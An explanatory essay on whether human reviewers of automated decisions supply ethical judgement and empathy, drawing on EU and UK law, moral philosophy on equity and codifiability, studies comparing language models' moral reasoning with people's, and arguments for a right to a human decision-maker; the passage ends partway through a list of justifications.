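# Can Human Oversight Supply Ethical Judgement and Empathy to Automated Decisions?

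## The claim that human reviewers bring ethical judgement to automated decisions

Human oversight is any arrangement in which a person can check, change or stop what an automated system decides or recommends. Public authorities and companies use such systems to assess benefit claims, screen job applicants, approve loans and support medical diagnosis. Lawmakers in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States have written or proposed rules that keep a person in the process. Supporters of these rules often argue that a person can exercise ethical judgement and feel empathy for whoever the decision concerns, and that software cannot. Whether human reviewers actually do so is partly a philosophical question and partly a factual one.

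Suppose software refuses a woman's claim for housing support because the income on her form doesn't match payroll records, and the file then goes to an official. The payroll records are out of date, because she gave up her job two months ago to nurse her mother. Since then she has lived on loans from a neighbour, which the form has no box for. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, discusses similar cases in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). The EDPS argues that welfare software should alert a person when income records conflict with declared income or when a claimant's hardship is undocumented.

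The official in this story is a reviewer, the person who examines an individual automated decision or recommendation. If she departs from the system's recommendation, she overrides it. She might correct the income figure, and she will sign the result so that the claimant knows who is accountable for it. A careful clerk with no moral insight could do both. The reviewer might also see that the claimant is in trouble for a reason most people would respect, and ask whether the rules leave any room for that.

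### Decisions, recommendations and scores

In an automated decision, the system's output takes effect without anyone judging the individual case. A recommendation proposes an outcome that an official can adopt or reject. A risk score only estimates how likely something is, as a number or category. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation. Such a score does not include a judgement about what ought to happen, so someone has to decide how much risk justifies detaining a person. If the officer does not, whoever drew the line between "moderate" and "high" has in effect made that decision.

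These categories blur in practice. The EDPS argues that a process is in effect automated if an official accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, and that organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations should presume they are running an automated system. Most field research on reviewers concerns statistical risk scores like Durham's. The findings may not apply to language models, which are newer and can explain their recommendations in fluent prose.

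Reviewers also enter the process at different points. An official who approves each decision sees every file before anything takes effect, though perhaps for only a minute. An official who monitors many decisions watches for signs of trouble, which a routine refusal may not show. An official who handles appeals deals only with people who complain, but does hear their side. Lawmakers do not always make clear which of these roles they want. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, an overview of US bills from Just Tech, a Social Science Research Council programme, describes provisions that variously demand "oversight", "meaningful review" or "intervention", and finds that they differ on whether a person decides from the start or comes in later. Under EU law on online platforms, software may make the first decision to remove a post, with qualified staff becoming involved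 afterwards. A contribution to Verfassungsblog (2025), a blog on constitutional law, asks how such an intervention makes a decision legitimate, since the person's presence may be largely symbolic.

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, sort the arrangements by how far the person's answer can change the result. They borrow a device from computability theory, the oracle machine: a program that pauses at certain points, puts a question to an outside source, and carries on with whatever answer comes back. Here the outside source is the person. A question counts as "real" only if different answers lead to different sets of possible outputs, and the option of halting the whole process does not count. This gives them three arrangements:

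- In "trivial monitoring" the program asks no real questions, so the person can stop it and do nothing else.
- In "endpoint action" it asks exactly one, at the end, and the answer becomes the output.
- In "involved interaction" it asks more than one, possibly with no limit fixed in advance.

How much the official can help the woman with the housing claim depends on what the official is able to do. If the official can only block the refusal letter, she ends up with no decision, however sorry the official feels for her. An official who can choose between granting and refusing the claim can help her. One who can phone the employer and have the software reassess the claim can also correct the error that led to the refusal. Chiodo and colleagues think involved interaction has the most potential for safety and human agency. But they also find that the more the person and the machine pass the work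 back and forth, the harder it becomes to say who is responsible for the outcome.

### Three reasons for keeping a person

In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) reviewed the literature on human oversight and fairness and found three justifications for oversight, one of which is that people catch errors and bias. Their example is border control, where software analyses passenger records to pick out possible criminals. The software yields only probabilities, so police officers decide whom to investigate further. They also list the standard objections that reviewers may rely on the system too much, have too little time, or know too little to challenge it.

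Another justification for human review is that a person must be accountable for what software does, because nobody can sue software or deter it with a penalty. A doctor who confirms a machine's diagnosis, for example, takes responsibility for the treatment that follows. But that person can also absorb the blame for a faulty system and so help to keep it running. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for someone in this position.

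The remaining justification is that people bring empathy and attention to context. Corrêa and colleagues describe a teacher whose student keeps failing. The teacher talks to the student, learns that they have an undiagnosed condition or have to care for younger siblings, and offers a later deadline or a different form of assessment. They also describe an employee who misses deadlines after a bereavement. A considerate manager makes allowances, while a system that applies fixed metrics flags the employee as underperforming and triggers a penalty.

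The claim about empathy and context is the one at issue here, and it demands more of a reviewer than the other two do. A reviewer can satisfy the demand for accountability without ever changing a decision, simply by being answerable for it. Researchers can often check a reviewer's success at catching errors against the facts: the payroll record was out of date or it was not. If empathy is to justify keeping a reviewer because it makes decisions fairer, some decisions must come out differently, for morally good reasons, because a person was there. (A separate argument, from dignity, holds that people are owed a human decision-maker whatever the result.)

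The teacher example is persuasive, but the good outcome depends on more than empathy. The teacher already knows the student, has time to talk, learns a new fact from the conversation, and has the authority to move a deadline. If any of these were missing, the teacher's kindness would leave the student no better off. The comparison with the machine is also a little unfair, because the bad outcome comes from fixed standards without exceptions. A human manager who had to apply the same standards would produce the same outcome, and a rule-maker who foresaw bereavement could write an exception.

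Ethical judgement is deciding what ought to be done in a case by weighing the reasons that bear on it, including those not covered by any rule or score. In the housing case, these reasons include the mother's illness, the neighbour's loans, and fairness to other claimants who had similar troubles but never mentioned them. A reviewer can act on such reasons only if she has discretion, the freedom to choose among several permitted decisions.

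Empathy can involve understanding another person's situation, sharing their feelings, and caring what happens to them. Corrêa and colleagues combine these when they define empathy as an ability to understand and react to other people's emotions and circumstances, through both emotional and cognitive responses. But a person can easily have one without another. A fraudster may understand a victim's situation perfectly and not care about it. An official may share a claimant's distress but misunderstand its cause, and another may care a great deal about claimants while feeling very little. Which kind of empathy a reviewer needs depends on the decision. For the housing claim, understanding the situation and caring about it would probably be enough.

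### What the law asks of a reviewer

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally bars organisations from making decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on a person solely by automated processing, with exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. The Article 29 Working Party, which then brought together the EU's national data protection authorities, said that human involvement must be more than a "token gesture" for a decision not to count as solely automated. According to Corrêa and colleagues, the test is whether the reviewer has "the authority and competence to change the decision". The law firm Hunton's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* reports that, under the draft guidelines, when someone asks for human intervention, the reviewer should assess all the relevant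 data, including whatever that person has supplied.

The EU's Court of Justice has taken a similar position. In a case on airline passenger records, it held that member states must give reviewing agents clear and precise rules. Corrêa and colleagues read its later judgment on the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA as requiring human involvement that can really influence the outcome. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22.

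The EU's AI Act describes the reviewer's role in more detail. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. Corrêa and colleagues divide the abilities that reviewers must have into understanding and acting. Reviewers must understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and be aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. They must also be able to disregard the output, intervene, or stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must choose reviewers with competence, training and authority, and support them. These duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", that an amendment had postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December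 2027 and 2 August 2028.

Corrêa and colleagues find that these provisions support empathy only weakly. The Act does not guarantee reviewers enough time for each case, and the measures in Article 14 are mostly technical, such as interfaces. The drafters also assumed that explanations help reviewers. Experiments suggest that people often treat an explanation as a general sign of the system's competence without engaging with its content, which makes them less inclined to look into the affected person's circumstances.

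In the United Kingdom, section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with new rules, fully in force since 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying that test must consider how far profiling produced the decision. For most personal data, organisations may now take significant decisions solely by automated means if they give the affected person information about the decision and let that person make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Ministers may define by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement. The threshold is much lower for the intelligence services. Their process does not count as entirely automated if it includes an opportunity for a person to accept, reject or influence the result.

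The data protection regulator, the ICO, tells employers that they may either involve a person meaningfully, which takes the decision outside the rules on automated decisions, or automate fully with the safeguards. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, points out that the four safeguards therefore no longer apply once a person is meaningfully involved, even if the machine's recommendation strongly influenced the outcome. If software alone refused the woman housing support, she would have a statutory right to make representations and to have a person intervene. She loses those particular rights if an official has reviewed and signed the refusal, on the assumption that the official's involvement makes up for them.

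Huq argues that an older doctrine of public law can fill part of this gap. Since the *Tameside* case of 1976, a public authority must ask itself the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information it needs to answer it. When an authority relies substantially on a machine's recommendation, Huq thinks those steps should include finding out whether the system is suitable and reliable. The doctrine is weak, though, because courts intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient. The legal scholar Paul Craig has questioned whether that standard is demanding enough for decisions that AI contributes to significantly.

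The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights also has doubts. In September 2026, its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* called for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, highlights the committee's warning that the "mere presence" of a person does not amount to meaningful involvement. The committee thinks a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs real permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. He also cites Ben Green's survey of 41 oversight policies, which found that the policies often assume abilities reviewers do not reliably have. According to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint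 Committee on Human Rights*, the government has missed its deadline for responding and has made no commitments in reply.

Very little in these legal standards concerns empathy. Section 80 of the UK Act does not use the word or refer to moral judgement. The Working Party's test covers authority and competence, and the abilities listed in Article 14 concern understanding and controlling a machine. Corrêa and colleagues had to take empathy from the scholarly literature and then ask how well the AI Act could accommodate it. The provisions that come closest are those that let the affected person speak, because a reviewer who hears about the sick mother at least has something to respond to. An organisation could comply with all of these rules and still employ reviewers who understand the software thoroughly but give no thought to the people it assesses.

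### What has to go right

Chiodo and colleagues cite four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues (2024): the reviewer must understand the system, have the self-control to act on her own judgement, have the power to intervene, and have intentions that fit the purpose of the oversight. Those conditions would be enough for a reviewer in a power station, but a reviewer who is supposed to improve a decision morally must also know something about the person it affects and respond well to what she knows.

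That makes six steps. If each succeeded in nine cases out of ten, independently of the others, a reviewer would complete all six in only about 53 per cent of cases. The nine-in-ten rate is invented for illustration, and in a real office the steps are not independent, since an official with too many files will notice less and defer more. Many failures leave the automated decision standing, but a reviewer who responds to the wrong things, or overrides in the wrong cases, makes the decision worse.

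1. The reviewer must have something to add, which means that some moral reason bears on the case and the rule or prediction leaves it out.
2. The reviewer must see the facts behind that reason, whether in the file or from the person concerned.
3. Those facts must move the reviewer rightly, so that her concern follows the claimant's need and not, say, the claimant's charm.
4. The reviewer must reach her own judgement and not simply take over the machine's.
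5. The reviewer must override the system where it is morally mistaken and leave it alone where it is not.
6. The reviewer's employer and the law must allow her to override, in daily practice as well as on paper.

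## What a human might judge that a rule or a prediction leaves out

A reviewer can improve a decision morally only if the rule or prediction behind it has left something out. Aristotle gave the classic argument that rules always will. In *Book 5* of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he discusses equity, the correction of a law in a case that its general wording doesn't fit. He argues that lawmakers have to speak in universal terms, but on some subjects no universal statement is correct, so they settle for "what holds for the most part". He attributes the resulting errors to the variety of human affairs, not to the law or the lawmaker. Aristotle says a judge should decide an unforeseen case as the lawmaker would have if they had known the facts. He compares such a decision to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to the shape of the stone.

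Some of these errors in the law are oversights. Lawmakers knowingly accept others, because a law that covered every case would be endless. In the *Rhetoric*, reprinted in *The Complete Aristotle*, Aristotle remarks that a lifetime would be too short to list every kind and size of weapon that can wound someone.

Suppose the housing office has now corrected the payroll record of the woman who left work to nurse her mother, but a different rule makes anyone who gives up a job voluntarily wait six months for support. The rule is sensible, since without it people could stop working at their neighbours' expense. The woman did leave voluntarily, since nobody dismissed her and she could have stayed. The rule, correctly applied to accurate facts, therefore leaves her without support while she nurses her mother and runs up debts. An equitable official would ask what the lawmakers wanted to prevent.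 They wanted to deter people who would rather not work from quitting, and they would probably have exempted this woman if someone had described her to them.

Aristotle's test also limits what the official can do. If the lawmakers had considered carers and decided to make them wait, perhaps to save money, equity in his sense would not justify granting the claim. Even if she thought the law unjust, she could not say she was completing it by granting the claim.

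The lawmakers could later add an exception for carers. Then someone will leave work to nurse a dying friend, and someone else will leave to look after a parent who has three other children living next door. Each exception is another general rule with its own unforeseen cases. But each one also improves the law, which may eventually fail so rarely that a reviewer who often errs would do more harm than good. Aristotle's argument implies that rules will sometimes fail, but it doesn't establish how often.

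### Missing facts, wrong targets and reasons outside any prediction

Aristotle's lawmakers made rules, whereas many automated systems make predictions. A statistical prediction relies literally on what holds for the most part, because it assigns a person the rate at which similar people reoffended or failed to repay. It can leave out something morally important in several ways, which call for different remedies.

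A judge may know facts about a case that an automated system lacks. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, represents the prediction of an assessment tool as *f*(*X*), where *X* is recorded characteristics such as age, charges and criminal history. It represents the judge's prediction as *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*), where *U* is what the tool does not observe about the case, such as signs of remorse or a gang tattoo, and *ε* is noise, such as the judge's tiredness or a defendant's manner. A judge who is open to *U* is also open to *ε*, and may not know which influenced her. She may not be able to tell, for example, whether a defendant's apparent remorse is real.

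In the housing case, the mother's illness belongs to *U*. The office could make it part of *X* by adding a question to the form about why the claimant left work. When a fact is missing, the solution may therefore be a longer form rather than a human reviewer.

A system can also have all the facts and still predict something that is the wrong basis for a decision. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, describes a college that wants to admit the applicants most likely to succeed in their studies. Some applicants have better prospects because their parents paid for test preparation, and others have worse ones because of racism or sexism at the college itself. Binns argues that awarding places on such predictions, even accurate ones, would be unjust to the extent that success depends on circumstances outside the applicants' control. The college could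 respond by changing what it measures, for instance by giving extra credit for an exam that an applicant sat in a second language.

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021), in *Proceed with Caution*, describe a mortgage lender whose software predicts defaults accurately and treats applicants with equal risk equally. One applicant is a single mother whose career has suffered because she could find no affordable childcare. Another application comes from a couple in a district that has underfunded schools and that lenders shunned for decades because of its residents' race. A third applicant poses the same risk but has faced no comparable injustice. The software gives them all the same answer, and since its predictions are correct, no test of accuracy will reveal a problem. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach think the cases differ morally, because injustice explains why some of the applicants are poor risks.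 They want the software's designers to take such information into account and its users to deliberate about it.

Finally, some reasons for a decision do not concern anything a system could predict. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that judges may also weigh retribution, which depends on what an offender deserves for something already done. Similarly, if an official had assured the woman in writing that leaving her job would not affect her claim, the letter would be a strong reason to grant it but would not help a forecaster predict anything about her. Blame and predicted risk can also conflict. Youth raises a defendant's predicted risk of reoffending but on many views lowers the blame, which may help explain why judges are often lenient to young defendants. More data will not settle how much weight each consideration deserves. However, lawmakers can write rules about promises and blame, which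 a computer might apply, so this is a limit of predictions rather than of all automated decisions.

### Individual justice and like cases

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, defends the stronger claim that there is one kind of justice only human judgement can meaningfully serve. He calls it individual justice, the idea that each case should be assessed on its own merits, without generalising from other cases. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer calls it "individualised" or "particularised" justice, and German lawyers call it *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, justice in the particular case.

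Much of the reasoning comes from Binns's earlier paper. A trained model represents a person as a set of features and predicts her future from what happened to earlier people who shared them, so anyone else with those features gets the same result. Designers can make the comparison group smaller by adding features, but the prediction is still based on a group. A human reviewer can consider information that the model does not use and mitigating circumstances that it cannot take into account. Binns concludes that the reviewer "may be able to serve the aim of individual justice".

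Individual justice differs from what computer scientists call "individual fairness", which requires a model to give similar results to people who are similar in the respects that matter for the task. Group fairness compares results or error rates between groups such as men and women, and consistency requires the same decision in identical cases. All three involve comparing people, which individual justice, taken strictly, forbids. A model could therefore be perfectly consistent and individually fair without doing individual justice to anyone.

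Geddes (2022) argues in *The Death of the Legal Subject* that people have reason to object to being judged by comparison with others, because it can disregard their own choices. A court might convict you of getting into a concert without paying because 99 per cent of the audience did, even though you bought a ticket. Your decision to pay would make no difference to how the court treated you, and you would be punished for what other people did. If courts worked this way, people would also have less reason to obey the law. An honest claimant whose postcode has a high rate of fraud could make the same complaint.

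However, human judges generalise too. Geddes also imagines a pedestrian who has been hit by a ride-sharing car. In one version, a witness who is right 80 per cent of the time says it was an Uber. In another, there is no witness, but 80 per cent of the ride-sharing cars in the area are Ubers. People regard the witness as a better basis for liability, although the probability is the same. Yet the witness is worth hearing only because such witnesses are usually right, which is a generalisation. Schauer himself has argued that decisions which seem to look only at the individual also depend on generalisations. An official who believes the woman's story is relying on what she knows about how people behave when a parent falls ill.

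If individual justice means judging without any generalisation, probably no human has ever provided it. A more modest version of Binns's argument still holds. A risk score uses features that its designers chose in advance, while a reviewer can notice that something else matters and ask about it. Software that reads free text and asks questions could do some of this too.

Individual justice can also conflict with consistency, which matters morally in its own right. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach hold that a procedure is just only if it treats like cases alike. If one official exempts the woman from the six-month wait and a colleague refuses another carer with the same history, the second carer has a legitimate grievance. Binns identifies this tension as a challenge for human review, and adds that applying human judgement unevenly may distribute individual justice unequally. For example, if an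 office refers only borderline scores to its officials, all other claimants get the model's output without a hearing.

The conflict is less deep than it looks, because the maxim does not specify which similarities count. If caring for a parent is a good reason to leave work, the woman's case differs from that of someone who quit out of boredom. An official who exempts her is following the maxim, provided that she also exempts the next carer. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach infer that consistency requires human judgement, since only human agents can deliberate about which cases are relevantly alike. But once an official has decided that carers are different, the office can write that down as a rule and have software apply it to everyone. Much of what equity adds can be turned into rules this way. The unfairness persists when officials make exceptions without recording them, or when other carers'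 files never reach an official.

### Whether rules can capture moral judgement

Some philosophers think this process of turning judgements into rules could never be completed. John McDowell argued in 1979 that however subtle a moral code was, there would always be cases in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) explains his alternative, which is that a good person knows what to do because their character leads them to see the situation in a distinctive way.

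Jonathan Dancy takes a more radical position in *Moral Particularism*, his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He argues that a fact which favours an action in one case may be irrelevant in another and count against the action in a third. A law against something is usually a reason not to do it, but if the law intrudes on private life, it can be a reason to do it in protest. Similarly, money coming in normally suggests that a claimant can manage, but the claimant in the housing case borrowed from her neighbour because she couldn't. Dancy thinks experienced moral judges know a range of differences that a fact can make, much as competent speakers know many uses of the word "and" without having a formula that covers them all.

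In 2015 Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser turned these ideas into an objection to autonomous weapons. *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), a blog post by the philosopher John Danaher, sets out their argument in steps. Applied to machines in general, it runs as follows:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that an exhaustive list of principles could capture it.
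2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Therefore, machines cannot exercise moral judgement.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but both are open to doubt. Against the second, some philosophers reply that Dancy's examples are compatible with a code. A rule could state that borrowed money counts as income unless the claimant borrowed it for necessities and has to pay it back. Dancy answers that even if such principles existed, they would be "cosmic accidents". His critics also argue that people could hardly apply moral skill to new situations unless morality had patterns for them to learn. McDowell's point about seeing what to do doesn't rule out a code either, since a fluent speaker can just see that a sentence is ungrammatical even though grammar has rules. Philosophers have not settled this dispute, but a supporter of human review can rely on the weaker claim that no existing rule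 book is complete, which hardly anyone denies.

The first premise is weaker. Danaher objects that programmers need not write moral principles down, because a machine can infer its own from many sample cases. Later research supports him. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers used a simple linear method to detect moral categories in a language model's internal activity. This suggests that a model can form moral concepts from large amounts of text without explicit moral teaching. Not everyone may share these concepts, since training mainly on English text can tilt a model towards the values of rich Western societies.

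A defender of the argument could reply that a trained model is still a program, so its numerical parameters are a kind of code, but this changes the meaning of "codifiable". McDowell and Dancy argue against principles that a person could state and apply. They do not show that no computation could produce good moral judgements. If "codifiable" means that people could state the principles, the first premise is false of systems that learn. If it means that some computation could produce the judgements, McDowell and Dancy do not support the second premise.

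The argument still applies to software that follows a fixed list of rules, and to many risk scores. The Public Safety Assessment, which American courts use before trial, combines nine factors with fixed whole-number weights. This clearly doesn't cover everything that matters in deciding whether to detain someone.

Purves and his colleagues also argue that even a machine that behaved well would not be acting for moral reasons. Danaher tests this by imagining a soldier with sound moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, because he is slow and misreads the situation. The alternative is a machine that cannot respond to moral reasons but picks the wrong target 5 per cent of the time. It is hard to prefer the soldier if what matters is who gets shot. Likewise, if the case for human reviewers is that they make better decisions, a machine's lack of moral motives counts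 against it only where its decisions are worse.

### How language models compare with people

Experiments can now partly test whether machines recognise moral reasons. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) compared six language models with people in two experiments. In the first, they gave the models and a group of lay people 12 short moral scenarios from published research. They asked both which features of the situation matter morally, how much each one matters, why, what the overall conclusion is, and what further information would help. Another 590 people then compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each of these five points. No model did significantly worse than the lay people on any point, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four.

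However, published scenarios have usually been edited so that nearly every detail matters. For the second experiment, the researchers used 12 new scenarios with less morally loaded language and with the relevant facts mixed in with irrelevant ones. They also added answers from professional philosophers and recruited 586 new assessors. This time, three of the six models did significantly worse than lay people at identifying what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, with a coefficient of −0.35, which means assessors would prefer its answer to the lay person's in about 41 per cent of comparisons. Neither the other three models nor the philosophers differed significantly from lay people.

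The second experiment is closer to a reviewer's work, because a reviewer also has to work out which details in a file matter. But it doesn't establish a lasting human advantage. The differences were modest, and developers have since released much stronger models. The researchers also selected the best human answer to each scenario, which favoured the human side. They used dilemmas between individuals and deliberately left out the legal and institutional questions that a housing official faces.

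Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, tested newer models on a larger collection of cases. They used MoReBench, a set of 1,000 dilemmas for which professional philosophers had written rubrics listing the points that a good analysis should cover. Strong models' essays had covered only about 60 to 75 per cent of these points. Zhu and Lazar suspected that the comparison was unfair because the philosophers had written checklists rather than essays, so they asked models to write rubrics too. On a sample of 100 cases, rubrics from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 contained between 83.6 and 89.0 per cent of the points the philosophers had listed.

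The models also raised many points that the philosophers had not. In 100 cases chosen to favour the philosophers, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 instances where a consideration appeared only in a model's rubric and 2,542 where it appeared only in the philosopher's. Most of the difference came from points about how to reason well, such as separating facts from assumptions. The two sides were about level on consequences, harms and benefits, and the philosophers more often mentioned effects on someone's career or reputation. Zhu and Lazar found that 44 per cent of the philosophers' criteria were more specific than MoReBench's own instructions allowed. After they had these criteria rewritten, the average score for the models' original essays rose from 70.9 to 89.3 per cent.

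These figures call for some caution because language models did the scoring, and GPT-5.4 both took the test and proposed the rewritten criteria. A very small model, Llama 3.2 3B, captured 81.2 per cent of the philosophers' points, not far behind the best. This may be because basic moral knowledge is easy to learn from text, or because a long list of considerations will match most of another long list. Listing considerations is also easier than weighing them, and Zhu and Lazar accept that their method cannot fully test whether a model's recommendation follows from its reasons. No people wrote essays for comparison, so nobody knows whether a person would have scored above or below 70 per cent.

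Zhu and Lazar also summarise less favourable research. Shaw and colleagues (2026) found that irrelevant emotional context could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases. Cheung and colleagues (2025) found that models showed amplified human cognitive biases when making moral decisions. Haas and colleagues (2026) argue that producing acceptable answers is not evidence of real moral understanding. But Dillion and colleagues (2025) found that a language model could rival an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise.

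Taken together, this work seriously weakens the claim that only a human being can supply ethical judgement. Language models can identify most of the considerations that trained philosophers identify, and they do so without a fixed list of rules. Their judgement is less reliable when a case contains distractions, but human judges have the same weakness, as the *ε* in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's notation acknowledges. None of these studies compared a model with a working official who had the same file and the same rules to apply. (Experiments with AI judges come closer to that, and research on machine-generated empathy raises separate questions.)

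How much a reviewer can add therefore depends on what she is reviewing. A risk score includes no judgement about promises, blame or family illness, so almost any thoughtful person could add something to it. If a language model were given the woman's letter, its response would probably mention that she left work to care for her mother, and might suggest asking whether the rule allows exceptions. To improve on that response, the reviewer would need to know something that isn't in the letter or weigh the same reasons better.

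## What people are owed by a human decision-maker

Suppose a court lets software choose its sentences, and the software always picks the one a careful panel of judges would have picked. A man who gets twelve years can't complain that the sentence is wrong, but he might still complain that no person decided to lock him up.

Some philosophers and lawyers agree with this complaint and hold that people have a claim to a human decision-maker even when a machine would reach the same result. If they are right, it matters less that language models can list most of the moral reasons that philosophers list, because the claim does not depend on people judging better. For the same reason, the claim gives no grounds for expecting human reviewers to improve decisions. It may even favour a human decision that is worse than the machine's, in which case its defenders have to say how many extra mistakes they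 would accept.

### Someone to bear the weight

Christine Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that an AI's decision about someone's life or liberty can wrong that person even if human experts agree with it. She starts from what the philosopher Stephen Darwall (1977) called "recognition respect", the respect people can claim simply because they are moral agents, unlike the esteem they earn by doing something well. Susienka thinks this respect requires somebody to "bear the moral weight" of a decision that will change someone's life. A judge who imposes a life sentence must endorse it as her own judgement about this defendant, knowing what it will do to him.

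On this view, software cannot take the place of a human decision-maker, because it has no self-consciousness or emotions and does not share the vulnerability that lets people feel compassion for each other. The relationship also matters, because judges have duties to defendants, and doctors to patients, that they cannot pass on. Similarly, if you have hurt a friend, an apology from someone else does not settle what you owe, however well it is worded.

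Susienka says that people who hand over such decisions also harm themselves. A judge who has to impose a harsh penalty in person is likely to keep asking whether the law should allow it, and citizens who leave hard decisions to machines may lose the habit of taking responsibility for their society. These predictions about long-run effects could be false, but what a defendant is owed does not depend on them.

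One objection is that many human decision-makers don't bear the weight either. A magistrate at the end of a long list of cases may feel nothing about the last defendant. Susienka replies that this reflects badly on the magistrate. That is fair, but it means her argument sets a standard for human decisions without showing that they generally meet it. She also accepts that someone whose group has suffered from biased courts might prefer an AI judge, and she would not rule that out. The affected person therefore seems able to waive the claim to a human decision.

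A reviewer could agree with the machine every time and still meet this standard, as long as she reached her own judgement about the person instead of just passing on the machine's output. In the housing case, the official would have to understand, and care, that her decision was leaving a woman in debt while the woman nursed her mother. Susienka doubts that requiring a reviewer's signature or letting her override the machine would secure this in practice, because reviewers face pressure to conform and work at a distance from the people affected.

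### Judges who could be judged in turn

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue from democratic equality that anyone who judges others in a democracy should also be liable to judgement. They call this role-reversibility. A juror who convicts a driver today could be on trial next year with that driver on the jury. She decides knowing that she might have been the defendant, and the verdict becomes a case of citizens governing themselves. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson do not rely on the usual defence of human judgement, that people catch errors machines miss, because they expect it to weaken as the technology improves.

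The criminal jury is their main example. They count role-reversibility among the best reasons for keeping juries, though they don't think it explains how juries came about. Nobody can put software on trial, so software cannot take part in this exchange of roles. They suggest that robot judges would become acceptable once there are robot defendants.

In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that role-reversibility makes mercy easier and that mercy is impossible to automate even in principle. The second claim is plausible for a program that shortens sentences under fixed conditions. Any defendant who met the conditions would be entitled to the reduction, and mercy is usually thought to go beyond what people are entitled to. The claim is less clear for a system that has learned from examples of mercy and follows no stated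 conditions.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility is only a means to other ends, which a society with AI judges might achieve differently. For example, human judges who could never stand trial might become careless or favour their own kind. If the purpose of role-reversibility is to prevent this, it might be unnecessary for software with no interests of its own. Someone who thinks citizens should not be subject to any power outside their own community will find this unsatisfying. The disagreement is about whether political equality concerns who holds power or only how they use it.

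Role-reversibility mainly concerns who the reviewer is. Almost any official meets it formally, since the same laws apply to her, although one with a secure job and a paid-off house may find it hard to imagine needing housing support. Her signature still isn't enough if she has only adopted the machine's recommendation, because the decision then came from a machine that nobody can judge in return. Similarly, a jury that only read out a computer's verdict would not have tried the case, even if it had the right members.

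### The right to be heard

Under American due process law, public agencies owe a person notice of a decision and an opportunity to be heard. Danielle Keats Citron argues in *Technological Due Process* that automation undermines both. If the notice doesn't meaningfully explain the decision, the person can't tell what to argue against, and the hearing officer may presume that the computer is right. Citron also warns that programmers inevitably change rules when they turn them into code, so a claimant may prepare her case around a rule that the software doesn't apply.

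A hearing is valuable partly because the claimant often knows things the office does not, and these can improve the decision. It can also matter to a claimant who loses, because the official has had to treat her as a person whose account could affect the outcome, and to give her an answer.

The right to be heard therefore requires a reviewer to let the claimant speak before the decision becomes final, to be willing to change her mind, and to respond to what the claimant says. Signing off a recommendation meets none of these requirements, however carefully she has read the file. On this view, it is odd that UK law withdraws the statutory right to make representations once an official is meaningfully involved, because an official can be thoroughly involved without ever hearing from the claimant.

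It is less obvious that the listener must be human. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, an essay on appeals against automated decisions, mentions the usual reason, that people can respond to new arguments and information in a way a mechanical process cannot. This is true of a risk score with a fixed list of inputs, but much less true of a language model, whose answer can change with every sentence the claimant adds. Anyone who still insists on a human listener probably thinks that being heard is a form of recognition, and so also needs an argument like Susienka's.

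### Doubts about a right to a human decision

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the American legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) doubts that any of this supports a general legal right. He notes that European law contains such a right and that American courts have moved towards one. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a risk score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely live under supervision in the community. But Huq thinks no jurisdiction has defined the right precisely or justified it clearly.

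Aziz Huq examines four possible justifications:

- Human decisions might be more accurate across the population.
- Individuals have an interest in taking part in a decision and in giving and receiving reasons.
- Machines might not give each case individual or properly reasoned consideration.
- Automated decisions might harm society more widely, for example by shifting power.

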